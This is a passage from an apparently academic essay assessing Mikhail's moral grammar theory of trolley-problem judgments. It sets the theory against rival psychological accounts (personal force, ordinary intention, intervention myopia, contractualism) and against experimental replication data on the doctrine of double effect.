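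Finally, the calculation treats each verdict as settled. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, only 52% condemned the act in Ned's case, while 62% permitted Oscar's. If a few more people had judged Ned's act permissible, the correct pattern would have been a different one of the 4,096, and the model would not have predicted it.

### What a fitted list cannot do

New cases immediately reveal the flaw in the rule about names. If we call Hank "Bill" and change nothing else, nobody will change their mind about the switch. New cases can also restore confidence in a principle that was fitted with too much freedom. Suppose that a theorist used twelve choices to fit twelve verdicts, and someone else then wrote ten more cases. If the principle got all ten right, the chance of doing so by luck would be 1 in 1,024, again assuming that the verdicts are random. This holds only if nobody adjusts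 the principle in between, because a verdict used to build a principle cannot also test it. The critics are therefore partly right about history. It matters which cases the theorist had already seen, though not how she thought of a clause.

Strange cases are especially good tests because people are unlikely to have memorized a verdict on them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to thought experiments like Footbridge. In *Moral Heuristics or Moral Competence?*, Mikhail (2005) replies that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences normally use exotic and unfamiliar stimuli to construct theories. Vision researchers, for example, learn a great deal from optical illusions that people don't encounter in everyday life.

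A grammar should also be economical, meaning that each clause should cover many cases, however long the full statement is. The clause about long objects applies to countless English sentences with a verb and an object, whereas a clause that applies only to one bomb on one bridge just records the verdict on that case.

Even a principle that predicts well and has no unnecessary parts may describe the mind incorrectly. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, says that a descriptively adequate theory must account for more of the data than its competitors, make correct predictions and correctly describe its target. Martin adds that we mostly infer the third from the first two. That inference is risky. Astronomers used Ptolemy's system for centuries to predict the positions of the planets tolerably well, but the planets do not move on epicycles.

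We would therefore like evidence of the act trees that does not come from verdicts. Linguists have looked for similar evidence of sentence structure. In 1965 Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever played people a recorded sentence in one ear and a click in the other, and asked them where in the sentence the click had come. People tended to place it nearer to the boundary between major parts of the sentence than it was. (Researchers later disagreed about whether the error arose when people heard the click or only when they answered.) The closest equivalent for moral grammar is to ask people the questions about "by" and "in order to" without asking whether the agent did wrong. If their answers fit the trees, the trees are more than a convenient summary of the verdicts.

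### Awkward verdicts

A moral grammarian can avoid overfitting by dismissing verdicts that disagree with the model as performance errors, on the grounds that the person was tired or confused. But if this reply is always available, no verdict can count against the theory. Martin argues that if the model cannot accommodate some verdicts, either its proponents have the wrong rules or moral grammar is the wrong model. The obvious way to avoid this dilemma is to call those verdicts errors.

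The same question came up in the first debates about Rawls. In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, Thomas Nagel objected that native speakers have an authority over their language that ordinary people lack over morality. If all English speakers accept a sentence, it is English, but an act that everyone condemns may still be innocent. Nagel concluded that a good ethical theory can lead us to change our intuitions, whereas a linguistic theory has to explain the data.

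Mikhail devotes a chapter of *Elements of Moral Cognition* to Nagel's criticisms and replies with the distinction between competence and performance. Even in linguistics, native speakers' judgments do not always settle whether a sentence is grammatical. Almost everyone who hears "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" rejects it. But it is built in the same way as "The rat the cat bit died", which is acceptable, and one can work out on paper that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. Linguists therefore usually count the long sentence as grammatical and attribute its rejection to the limits of the listener's memory.

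This is a good answer to Nagel's contrast, but it makes the worry about performance errors more pressing. If theorists in both fields may overrule people's judgments, something has to stop them from doing so whenever it suits them. In the case of the rat, there are several reasons to blame memory rather than the grammar. Other tasks, such as repeating long strings of digits, show that memory is limited. The difficulty increases with each embedded clause, as it should if memory is the cause, and decreases when the listener gets time and paper. Adding a special ban on double insertion to the grammar would be less economical and would explain nothing new.

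An appeal to performance in ethics should meet similar standards. The theorist should name the disturbing factor before seeing which verdicts it would remove, show that it disturbs other judgments too, and apply the same factor to the verdicts she likes. If the 48% who said Ned may throw the switch answered in haste, the 52% who said he may not presumably did too.

A case from the philosopher Peter Unger shows how hard this can be. A trolley is heading for six people. The options are to do nothing, to turn it onto a track with three people, to send another trolley with two passengers into its path, or to use a remote control to send a large man on motorized roller skates into its path, killing him. In *Off Her Trolley?*, Norcross (2008) describes trying this case on several classes. He sent a random half of the students out and gave the other half all four options, and 75% to 85% of that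 half said one may use the man on skates. He then brought the rest back and gave them only the options of doing nothing or using the man. In all but one class, 65% to 75% of these students said one must do nothing. Yet everyone in both groups said the two middle options made no moral difference.

Under Mikhail's model, sending the man to his death is wrong with or without the other options, because the collision is a means. A moral grammarian will therefore want to say that the longer list of options confused people. Norcross, a consequentialist, thinks that one may use the man in either version, and could just as easily say that the shorter list misled them. We can't tell from the shift alone who is right. Someone would have to show that either long or short lists impair judgment where nothing else is in dispute.

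Mikhail makes a related point against Sunstein, who thinks that many moral judgments come from rules of thumb that go wrong. Mikhail argues that Sunstein, by concentrating on mistakes, offers a theory of performance errors without a theory of competence. We do need some idea of the correct output to identify an error. But the moral grammarian also has to identify errors and set them aside to find out what the competence is. Linguists avoid this circularity by using independent evidence about memory and attention, and moral grammarians can do so only if they have evidence of the same kind.

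In papers from 1979 and 1980 on wide reflective equilibrium, the ambitious form of the method, Norman Daniels pointed out a reason for discarding judgments that applies in ethics but not in linguistics. An argument may persuade someone to give up her objection to pushing the man off the bridge, even though she was calm, attentive and well informed when she first objected. Her original judgment reflected her competence accurately, so it was not a performance error, but she now disagrees with it.

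Mikhail's general answer to such objections is to separate the description of moral judgment from its justification. This makes Daniels's point harmless to the descriptive theory, but it also means that a theorist may not remove a verdict from the data on the grounds that philosophers have good arguments against it. If most people carefully reach a verdict that seems foolish, an accurate moral grammar has to yield that verdict.

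### Kamm's method

Frances Kamm hardly uses the notion of performance error. In a passage that Norcross quotes from *Intricate Ethics*, she tells her readers not to dismiss some of their judgments as errors just because they conflict with a simple and plausible principle. They should assume that a different principle, which may surprise them, can account for all of their judgments. They should also examine their own judgments instead of taking surveys, because "much more is accomplished when one person considers her judgments" and tries to analyze their grounds.

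Kamm does take precautions, which she describes in an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*. She says she has no considered judgment about a case until she can picture it in detail, down to the direction of the tracks. Then a verdict comes to her, followed by a sense of which factor is responsible. She compares this to looking at a painting for a long time. She also varies the cases to guard against general principles that people accept too quickly.

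Kamm's method and Mikhail's lead to opposite verdicts about nearly the same case. Ned's story resembles Thomson's Loop Case, in which the side track curves back toward the five, and the trolley would hit them from the other side if the one man's body did not stop it. Thomson thought that one may turn the trolley, and Kamm agrees. She explains this with the Doctrine of Triple Effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring something about from acting because it will come about. The bystander turns the trolley in order to remove the threat that the five face now. He would not turn it unless the man were there to stop it afterward, but he does not turn it in order to hit the man. Mikhail's model treats the collision as a means and so forbids turning the trolley. Both principles are intricate, so intricacy gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

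Kamm later absorbed this doctrine into a larger one, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, which draws even finer distinctions. *Intricate Ethics*, Brand-Ballard's review of her book, gives some examples. One may drive five dying people to the hospital even if the vibrations will topple rocks beside the road and kill a bystander. But one may not do so on a road of loose rocks if the car itself will dislodge the rocks that kill him. Brand-Ballard remarks that Kamm has yet to find an intuition of hers that she cannot cover with a principle. If we count free choices, that is a reason for suspicion, because Kamm discards almost none of her intuitions and each odd verdict is likely to add to k.

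Kamm could defend relying on her own judgments by appeal to moral grammar. Linguists also rely mostly on their own ear for a sentence, which is reasonable because speakers of a language largely agree. At one point in *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm does cite Hauser's research as a sign that "the same deep structure is present in all persons", in which case one person's judgments would be enough. But Brand-Ballard replies that Hauser tested only some basic intuitions, not the many finer ones on which the book depends. Norcross has tried several of Kamm's crucial cases on students, colleagues, friends and family, and found nobody who agrees with her. If Kamm wants the psychological defense, she has to let other people's judgments count against her.

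She is also unsure she would want it. When Hauser told a research seminar that people in different cultures make the same distinctions in trolley cases, and a developmental psychologist told her that children do too, her reaction was: "That's terrible! I am just reporting some ingrained response!" She told Voorhoeve that it didn't really worry her, but that agreement does not show that a judgment is correct, since nearly everybody makes the same mistakes about probability.

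She also wants a principle to have a moral point, meaning that it expresses some value or conception of persons. When she finds a principle that explains her judgments but seems pointless, she says, she first assumes that she is missing something and thinks harder. But in the end she is prepared to give up the judgments. Her best-known proposal is that limits on harming people express their inviolability, a status that depends on what others are permitted to do to them, not on what actually happens to them.

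Kahane (2013), in *The armchair and the trolley*, argues that philosophers who work in this way depend on psychology. He starts from the premise that intuitions are reliable and concludes that psychological evidence should therefore play a significant part in justifying moral principles. Kamm's description of her method suggests why. She says that her inner eye focuses on one factor as "driving this judgement", which is a claim about what causes a verdict. The participants in Mikhail's experiments consistently could not state what caused theirs. Kamm is far more practiced than they were, but if she has picked out the wrong factor, she will look for the moral point of a distinction that did not produce her judgment.

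Kamm therefore needs some psychology, but the argument from competence lets Mikhail leave a clause unexplained as long as people really judge by it, just as a linguist need not explain why long objects should get special treatment. Kamm cannot use the argument this way, because she has undertaken to explain why it matters whether the car or its vibrations dislodged the rocks. Brand-Ballard finds that *Intricate Ethics* makes little progress on this task, although he adds that nobody can do everything at once.

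## Rival explanations of the same judgments

Kamm and Mikhail give opposite verdicts on Loop, but they agree that the verdict in Footbridge depends on the role the large man's body plays in the plan. Footbridge also differs from Bystander in that Ian uses his own muscles on his victim, and in that he moves a person, whereas Hank moves a train. Some psychologists explain the judgments by these differences. Others accept that people distinguish between means and side effects but deny that this requires a specifically moral principle.

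If one of these explanations is right, people may still follow the principle of double effect, perhaps along with other things. The principle may instead only summarize judgments that people reach in some other way. Or it may not even summarize them accurately once experimenters vary the cases.

### Personal force

Joshua Greene, a psychologist trained in philosophy, explains judgments about trolley cases by two processes that can conflict. One is deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits, which favors saving the five in every case. The other is a quick, alarm-like emotional response. The thought of pushing a man to his death triggers this response, while the thought of throwing a switch mostly does not. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene 2010) presents the general picture, in which distinct systems interact and compete, as an emerging consensus.

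In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues, Hauser among them, reported on six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes important for emotion. The patients were unusually willing to approve of sacrificing one person in emotionally charged dilemmas, but their judgments of other kinds of cases were normal. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of moral grammar, which holds that emotion only follows moral judgment and so predicts that the patients would still condemn pushing one person to his death to save others.

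The alarm theory also has to specify what sets off the alarm. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) propose that the trigger is personal force, which an agent applies when his own muscles generate the force that acts on the victim. Pushing someone with bare hands or a pole involves personal force, but shooting him or opening a trapdoor under him does not, because the force comes from an explosion or from gravity.

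People in New York and Boston each read one of four versions of Footbridge and rated the moral acceptability of the act on a nine-point scale. Pushing the victim by hand got an average of 3.89, and pushing him with a pole got 4.15. Dropping him through a trapdoor got 5.14 when the switch was beside him and 5.02 when it was far away. So neither touching the victim nor standing near him made a significant difference, but using muscles did. A second experiment, about a speedboat that must lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers, had the same result. People judged pushing the passenger out with an oar to be about as bad as pushing him by hand, and accelerating so that he fell off the back to be less bad.

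Doubt that the push would work does not seem to fully explain why people dislike it. Greene and colleagues asked participants what would probably happen in real life. Those who expected a worse outcome than the story promised rated the act lower, but the effect of personal force remained after the experimenters adjusted for this.

In all these versions the victim is used as a means, so another experiment varied that as well. A man stands on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that would turn the trolley. In one version, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off as a side effect. In the other, Joe has to push him out of the way to reach the switch. Two more versions used a looped side track and no personal force. In one, the trolley stops because it hits a man. In the other, a heavy weight behind the man stops it.

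The deliberate push had an average rating of 4.98, while the other three versions averaged between 5.85 and 6.25 and did not differ significantly from one another. Muscular force made no significant difference when the harm was a side effect, and neither did using the man as a means when no muscular force was involved. The doctrine of double effect condemns the push and permits the collision, as people tended to do, but it also distinguishes between the two loop cases, which participants rated similarly.

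The loop result is weaker than it looks. The two loop versions had 226 participants between them, so by the usual standard of significance the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Greene and colleagues also reanalyzed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study by Cushman, Young and Hauser. Here 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
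|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 |

Harming someone as a means lowers the rating by 1.61 points when the agent uses personal force and by 0.67, still a significant difference, when he does not. Personal force therefore amplifies the distinction between means and side effect but does not create it. In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2009 experiments in 45 countries. They found the effect of personal force in every cultural region, but clear evidence of its interaction with intention only in Western countries.

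A moral grammarian can reply that this account needs an act tree as much as Mikhail's does. An alarm that responds to pushing a man as a means, but not to knocking him down by accident, needs information about which events the plan requires. Greene and colleagues propose a subsystem that monitors action plans and rejects any in which harm is a goal that the agent achieves by personal force, and they cite Mikhail for the idea of harm as a goal. Their proposal is close to the weak form of Hauser and colleagues' claim.

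The grammarian can also say that personal force affects how strongly people condemn an act, but not whether it is forbidden. That would explain the gap between judgments of Victor and Ian. But nobody has shown that personal force also disturbs other judgments, as a performance factor should.

Greene (2016) acknowledges in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that the rival account also has gaps. He calls it an approximation, though he knows of no theory that fits better. People react badly to firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is more like throwing a switch than like pushing. They also distinguish direct from indirect harm in nonviolent cases, such as when a company unfairly raises the price of a cancer drug. Greene hopes to explain such cases by how people learn to associate types of action with bad outcomes.

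On this account, double effect only partly summarizes people's moral judgments. Whether someone is harmed as a means does affect those judgments, but mostly when the agent also applies force to the victim with their own muscles, a condition that no defender of double effect has ever included. Greene and colleagues ask whether philosophers who rely on these intuitions will accept the principle when it is tied to a factor that is hard to justify morally.

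### Ordinary ideas of cause and intention

Suppose John rolls a ball at some bowling pins, while Jane sees a ball rolling toward some pins and doesn't stop it. People may say that John caused the pins to fall more than Jane did, and that he intended it more, even if both wanted it to happen. If a child is in place of the pins, John will look morally worse than Jane. Explaining this doesn't require a moral rule about acts and omissions, because people already judged cause and intention differently in the case of the pins.

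Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, apply this reasoning to double effect by contrasting two models. In the basic model, a moral mechanism contains a rule that mentions means and side effects. In the derived model, a simple rule such as "it is wrong to intentionally cause harm" takes its input from the general system people use to work out who intended what. That system treats means as more intended than side effects, so people judge as if they were applying double effect.

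To test this, Cushman and Young had to account for the influence of moral judgments on people's views of cause and intention. In earlier work by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore wrote a moral and a nonmoral version of each story. In one moral version, Ed is driving five sick people to the hospital with a cord hanging out of his car, and the cord knocks a climber off a cliff. In the nonmoral version, Ed is on his way to the theater and the cord knocks a rock off the cliff. Twenty people read the moral stories and twenty others read the nonmoral ones. Each story belonged to a pair that differed in a single respect.

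In the nonmoral stories nobody did anything wrong, and the moral ratings within each pair did not differ. But people still rated an effect as more intended when the agent used it as a means than when he brought it about as a side effect. On a scale from 1 (very much intended) to 7 (not at all), means averaged 2.88 and side effects 4.03, and the difference went the same way in all six pairs. Ratings of causation were almost identical, at 2.71 for means and 2.66 for side effects. For acts and omissions, by contrast, ratings of causation differed more than ratings of intention.

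A second experiment, with 500 participants online, removed intention or causation from the stories to see which moral distinctions would survive. For example, a burglar escapes from a policeman by means of a falling barrel. It either hits a bystander, whom the policeman has to stop and help, or forces the policeman to dive aside and happens to hit the bystander too. Here the participants rated wrongness from 1 to 7:

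| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent intends and causes the harm | 5.75 | 5.44 |
| The agent tries and fails | 5.34 | 4.67 |
| The agent causes the harm by accident | 2.37 | 2.76 |

People still judged harm as a means to be worse when the attempt failed, but not when the harm was an accident. The derived model predicts this because an accident involves no intention for the general system to detect.

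If Cushman and Young are right, the moral part of the mind can be simple even though its judgments are intricate. They compare it to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of criminal law, which defines homicide in one sentence but relies on complicated doctrines of causation and culpability. The complexity that critics see in double effect would then come mostly from ordinary ideas about action.

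Defenders of moral grammar can accept much of this. Mikhail's act tree comes from Goldman's general theory of action, and Cushman and Young remark that the means-end analysis in Mikhail's model need not be specific to morality. Understanding a sentence also requires hearing and memory, which serve other purposes, yet linguists do not conclude from this that there is no grammar. A proponent still has to defend the list of prohibitions, and the principle that lifts them, as specific to morality.

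The models also differ in order, since Mikhail's listener judges the effects before she infers the intention, while in the derived model intention comes first. The nonmoral stories do not test Mikhail's order, because Ed's aim of getting to the theater is given in the story. In the moral stories, people thought an agent who touched his victim intended the death more than an agent who did not, although contact made no difference to intention in the matching nonmoral stories. Cushman and Young take this as evidence that moral judgments influenced the ratings, and Mikhail's order requires influence in that direction.

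Their model does not explain why contact itself is judged wrong, and they suggest that emotion may be responsible. The evidence is also narrow. The first experiment had twenty people in each condition, and nearly all the evidence, like nearly all the evidence for moral grammar, consists of responses to written stories. *Moral Dynamics*, a more recent attempt to explain moral judgment in terms of intuitive physics and psychology, warns that such stories may fail to trigger the perceptual processing that people ordinarily use.

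On the derived model, the principle of double effect accurately summarizes people's verdicts. Nobody has the principle in mind, even unconsciously, but people whose general ideas of intention work this way will mostly judge as it requires. A philosopher can still use it to predict which acts people will accept. Mikhail cannot accept the principle as only a summary, because his theory is supposed to describe the system that produces the verdicts.

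### What the agent moves

Michael Waldmann and his colleagues in Göttingen think these judgments depend mainly on whom or what the agent acts on. Suppose a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. Someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. In Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, 56 students each judged one of these two kinds of option in four settings. They generally recommended redirecting the threat and rejected moving the victims, and the effect was very large.

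Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this to attention. To evaluate an intervention, people compare what happens to the thing it moves with what would have happened otherwise. If the agent moves the bomb, they compare nine deaths with one. If he moves a guest, they compare that guest's death with his survival, and they give the other nine less weight without forgetting them. Waldmann and Dieterich call this "intervention myopia".

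These cases also fit double effect, because the guest on the bomb is a means. A second experiment tried to separate the two explanations. A train is heading for a bus with ten passengers, and 123 students rated one of three ways of saving them on a six-point scale:

- Redirecting the train to a side track, where it hits a bus with two passengers, got 4.85.
- Redirecting it to a looped side track, where the bus with two passengers is what stops it, got 4.74.
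- Pushing the bus with two passengers into the train's path got 3.73.

The second option uses the smaller bus as a means, and the instructions made clear that the train would otherwise return and hit the ten. Yet people rated it almost the same as the first.

Earlier studies, including Hauser, Cushman and colleagues' *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), had found a difference between such cases. Waldmann and Dieterich attribute this difference to the wording. The story in which the man stops the trolley called him a "heavy object", while the matching story in which his death is a side effect did not. Comparing a person to an object may make his death easier to imagine, or may simply make the agent seem callous. The objection applies to Ned and Oscar, the most important pair in Mikhail's case against theories about pushing.

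The bus, however, makes this a poor test of double effect. If the two passengers had jumped out, the empty bus would have stopped the train just as well. Judged by whether the plan needs the victim, their injuries are a side effect even on the loop, so double effect predicts the similar ratings. A moral grammarian could add that pushing an occupied bus into danger is a battery against the people inside. But the loop stories in Greene and colleagues do not have this flaw, since a man's body stops the trolley, and those stories did not show a significant difference either.

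The theory has trouble with other results from the same experiments. It does not explain why people judge a push worse than a trapdoor, since both move the victim. It must also explain why people accepted Joe's collision with the man on the narrow bridge, even though it changes the man's path as drastically as a push does. Waldmann and Dieterich could answer that Joe does not aim his intervention at the man, but then they need the agent's plan to identify the target. Cushman and Young also count their finding about causation against the theory, but less convincingly, because they asked how much the agent caused the outcome, while the theory concerns which part of the causal structure attracts attention.

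The group has since extended the idea. Judging one dilemma can change people's verdict on the next, and sometimes this happens in only one order. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) attribute this to which parts of the causal structure the first story highlights. *Causal models mediate moral inferences* (Waldmann, Wiegmann and Nagel, 2017) argues that causal relations matter because they shift attention among the victims. On this account, double effect does not explain the trolley verdicts. It matches them when using someone as a means involves moving him, as in Footbridge, but fails when one happens without the other. Waldmann and Dieterich do allow that people may also think it wrong to use others as means.

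Emmanuel Chemla, Paul Egré and Philippe Schlenker offer a causal account much closer to Mikhail's. In *Predicting Moral Judgments from Causal Judgments* (2013), they adopt his ideas that causal analysis is central to moral judgment and that language can reveal this analysis. Their model predicts verdicts from the balance of good and bad effects and from the victim's causal role, which they measure through people's judgments about causal descriptions. The model keeps something like double effect, but as two factors to weigh instead of a list of conditions.

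This method assumes that people settle on a causal description of an act before they judge it morally. The experiments in *Kill or die* suggest that moral judgment can also influence the causal description. People said "Adam killed the man" about direct harm and "Adam caused the man to die" about indirect harm. When the experimenters varied whether the victim was a person or an animal, and whether the agent was saving people or objects, moral judgments affected how direct the killing seemed, and therefore which verb people chose. Moral judgments may also affect how people answer Mikhail's questions about whether an agent did one thing "by" doing another.

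Moral verdicts also can't simply follow responsibility for the outcome. Sytsma and Livengood (2022), in *Causal attributions and the trolley problem*, found that people think the bystander ought to throw the switch, but consider her more responsible for the result if she does than if she doesn't. A model that also counts lives, such as the one by Chemla and his coauthors, can accommodate this.

### What everyone could accept

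Sydney Levine, who worked with Mikhail on the presumption of good will, has since developed a contractualist account with Fiery Cushman, Joshua Tenenbaum and others. Contractualism is the view that morality depends on what people could agree to, as in Rawls's original position. Levine and her colleagues make a psychological proposal, that ordinary people sometimes reason about agreement when they make moral judgments.

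*The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), by Levine and four colleagues, studies the question "What if everybody did that?" In the main story, several people fish in a lake, and a new hook lets them catch more fish. It does no harm if only a few people use it, but the fish will die out if many do. The experimenters varied how many others wanted to use the hook. People were more likely to condemn a man for using it when that number was high, even though his own use was harmless. Their judgments fit a model that calculates what would happen if everyone interested used the hook. Children showed a similar pattern.

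The man does the same thing with the same result in each version, so neither the actual consequences nor a fixed ban on the hook can explain the difference in judgments. Levine and her colleagues treat universalizing as one kind of moral reasoning, alongside reasoning from rules and reasoning from outcomes.

In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), Levine and colleagues argue that people sometimes decide whether they may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to if they bargained over it. For example, you normally may not break your neighbor's window. But if she is away and a pipe has burst in her kitchen, you can be confident she would agree to your breaking it, and hardly anyone would blame you.

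The newest general statement is *Resource-Rational Contractualism*, a paper by Levine, Nick Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman that appeared online in 2024. On this view, the ideal moral judgment is the one that rational bargainers would agree to, but bargaining over every encounter would take too long. People therefore use shortcuts, including rules and estimates of everyone's interests, and go back to considering what the bargainers would agree to when a shortcut gives a bad result or a case is new.

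The account's implications for trolley cases are less clear. Suppose that six workers draw lots each morning for their places, five on the main track and one on the side track. If they agree that a bystander should throw the switch, each worker's chance of dying in an accident falls from 5/6 to 1/6. The chances are the same if the sixth place is on a footbridge and they agree that a bystander should push whoever is there. Such an agreement permits both acts, so it does not explain why people condemn only the push. A contractualist can say that people apply a general rule against attacking others, which is a good shortcut in most of life. But then the rule must explain why people judge Hank and Ian differently, and we still need to know whether it depends on harming someone as a means, using muscular force or moving a victim.

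Moral grammarians can therefore reply that Levine has added to their theory instead of replacing it. Fishing and burst pipes are far from Mikhail's cases of battery and homicide, and people may have both a grammar for bodily harm and a method of reasoning about agreement. People can then continue to follow double effect, but only as one revisable shortcut among others. This still changes Mikhail's account, because nothing in his derivations lets a person reconsider a rule on the grounds that everyone would be better off without it.

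### Loop and Trapdoor

In Loop, the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. In Trapdoor, as in Victor's case, a switch drops a man from a footbridge into its path. Both men are means, and nobody pushes either of them. The accounts make different predictions about this pair:

| Account | Loop | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Personal force | No strong alarm, so acceptable | No strong alarm, so acceptable |
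| General ideas of intention | Intended harm, so wrong | Intended harm, so wrong |
| What the agent moves | Moves the trolley, so acceptable | Moves the victim, so wrong |
| Agreement before the workers know their places | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In the 2009 experiments, Loop averaged about 5.9 on the nine-point scale, and the two versions of Trapdoor about 5.1. Greene lists this difference among the results that his theory does not explain. Similarly, Mikhail found that more people would permit Ned's act, which is a version of Loop, than Victor's.

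Only the account based on what the agent moves predicts this difference without additions. The difference is modest, less than a point between groups in separate experiments, and participants rated even Trapdoor near the middle of the scale, not clearly wrong. Mikhail could get the same order by counting batteries, since Victor commits two and Ned one, but his model has no rule for that.

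## Whether the double effect pattern holds up in experiments

Evidence that people judge by double effect has to come mostly from cases like Loop and Trapdoor, in which nobody pushes anyone. Experimenters who vary only whether the harm is a means or a side effect find a much smaller difference than the famous one between Switch and Footbridge, and some find none.

### The Moral Sense Test

From September 2003 to January 2004, about 5,000 people answered trolley questions on a Harvard website called the Moral Sense Test. Hauser, Cushman, Young, Jin and Mikhail analyzed the answers in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Each read three dilemmas and one control story, in which the agent could save everyone without harming anyone. Hauser and colleagues excluded the 2.7% who accepted a death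 in the control story. For the main comparisons, they used only each person's answer to the first story, so that no earlier story could influence it.

In one story, Denise is a passenger on a runaway train whose driver has fainted. She can turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. 89% of readers thought this permissible, but only 11% thought it permissible for Frank to shove the man in Footbridge.

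The paper measures such differences with a statistic called *w*, which is 0 if the story makes no difference to the verdict and 1 if the story completely determines it. Researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.5 large. For Denise and Frank, *w* was 0.78. But Hauser and colleagues point out that at least three differences between the cases could explain the gap. Frank uses the man as a means, introduces a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one, and touches his victim.

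Ned and Oscar were supposed to isolate the first of these, since only Ned needs the train to hit the man. Of the people who read Ned's story first, 56% would let him throw the switch, compared with 72% for Oscar. The 16-point gap goes in the direction that double effect predicts and, with 2,612 people in the comparison, is very unlikely to be due to chance. But *w* was only 0.17, which means that the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in verdicts (the square of *w*), compared with about 61% for Denise and Frank.

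### Ned, Oscar and the majority

Hauser and colleagues conclude that people use the principle of double effect "as a group", but we can also work out bounds on how many individuals could have judged as the principle requires. Suppose that everyone had judged both stories, with neither judgment affecting the other. Mikhail's model says that they should permit Oscar's act and forbid Ned's. Since 72% permit Oscar's act and 56% permit Ned's, at least 16% would make both of these judgments. At most 44% could, because the other 56% permit Ned's act. More than half of the people in this sample would therefore disagree with the model about at least one of the two cases. The same arithmetic for Denise and Frank shows that at least 78% would permit her act and forbid his.

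The result is also a problem for Mikhail's rule that the more common answer counts as the considered judgment. In his own sample, 52% condemned Ned's act, but in the larger one, 56% judged it permissible. By his rule, the correct verdict on Ned changed from forbidden to permissible between the two samples, and the model is wrong about the larger one.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Phelan objects to the majority rule partly because the answers about Ned and Oscar are so similar. In Mikhail's figures, 10% of people permit Ian's push, 37% Victor's trapdoor, 48% Ned's switch and 62% Oscar's. With its cutoff at 50%, the rule gives Ned the same verdict as Ian, although Ned's figure is much closer to Oscar's. Phelan argues that without an explanation of why individuals differ, we can't conclude that the slightly more common response is the considered one.

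Other researchers have tried to repeat the comparison. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, set four results side by side, including one by the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman and an unpublished one by May himself. The percentages are those who thought the act permissible:

| | Mikhail | Hauser and colleagues | Zimmerman | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man stops the train | 48% | 56% | 89% | 77% |
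| An object behind the man stops it | 62% | 72% | 89% | 77% |

Two of the four experiments found no difference. Feltz and May think the studies that missed the difference were most likely too small to detect it. This is plausible, since Hauser and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs 391 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference the size of theirs, while 22 are enough to detect the difference between Denise and Frank. But small samples do not explain the failures of the majority rule. In three of the four experiments, most people permitted the act that Mikhail's model forbids, in two of them by a wide margin.

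Mikhail replied to Zimmerman and other commentators in a 2013 symposium on his book in the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*. *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*, the post that announced the reply, lists among its topics whether his trolley data are replicable, and the role of idealization and statistical data in the study of the mind. Idealization is the obvious defense, since it might let a moral grammarian set aside the people who disagree about Ned. But a theorist would first need independent evidence that the 56% had made a mistake and the 44% had not.

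### What people can say about their reasons

To compare operative with express principles, Hauser and colleagues asked people who had permitted Denise's act and forbidden Frank's to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned any real difference between the stories and claimed that the verdicts depended on it. This standard was so generous that a person could have met it by citing the fact that Denise is a woman and Frank is a man, yet only 30% of the 330 explanations they analyzed were sufficient. Many people cited a gut feeling, or defended Denise by counting lives and condemned Frank because killing is wrong, without saying why the number of lives saved didn't justify Frank's act. Of those who had read some moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of the others.

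These figures leave out another 267 explanations that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Some people had assumed, for example, that a man's body could not stop a train, or that the five would hear it coming. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people make up such assumptions because they cannot explain their verdicts. Some probably do, but if someone really forbade the shove because she doubted it would work, she gave her reason correctly, and double effect had nothing to do with her verdict.

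Only 5.8% of visitors who judged both Ned's and Oscar's stories in one session gave different answers, which made it harder to find people to question. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had seen only one story and asked them about the other, an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% permitted Oscar's act and forbade Ned's. After the researchers removed unclear explanations and those with added assumptions, 23 were left, and three of these were sufficient.

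This is a striking failure to explain, but the 33% is hard to interpret. Hauser and colleagues wrote only to people whose first answer agreed with double effect, those who had condemned Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. None of them could show the opposite pattern, so we cannot tell how many had noticed a difference and how many had changed their minds during those 20 weeks. Someone who had changed her mind would also have been unable to explain the difference between her verdicts.

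A better test compares several principles in the same people. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser gave each of 332 people 32 stories that formed 18 closely matched pairs. Six pairs compared a harmful act with a harmful omission, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six compared harm with and without physical contact. In one pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar to stop it. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop a man onto that track. People rated each act on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory.

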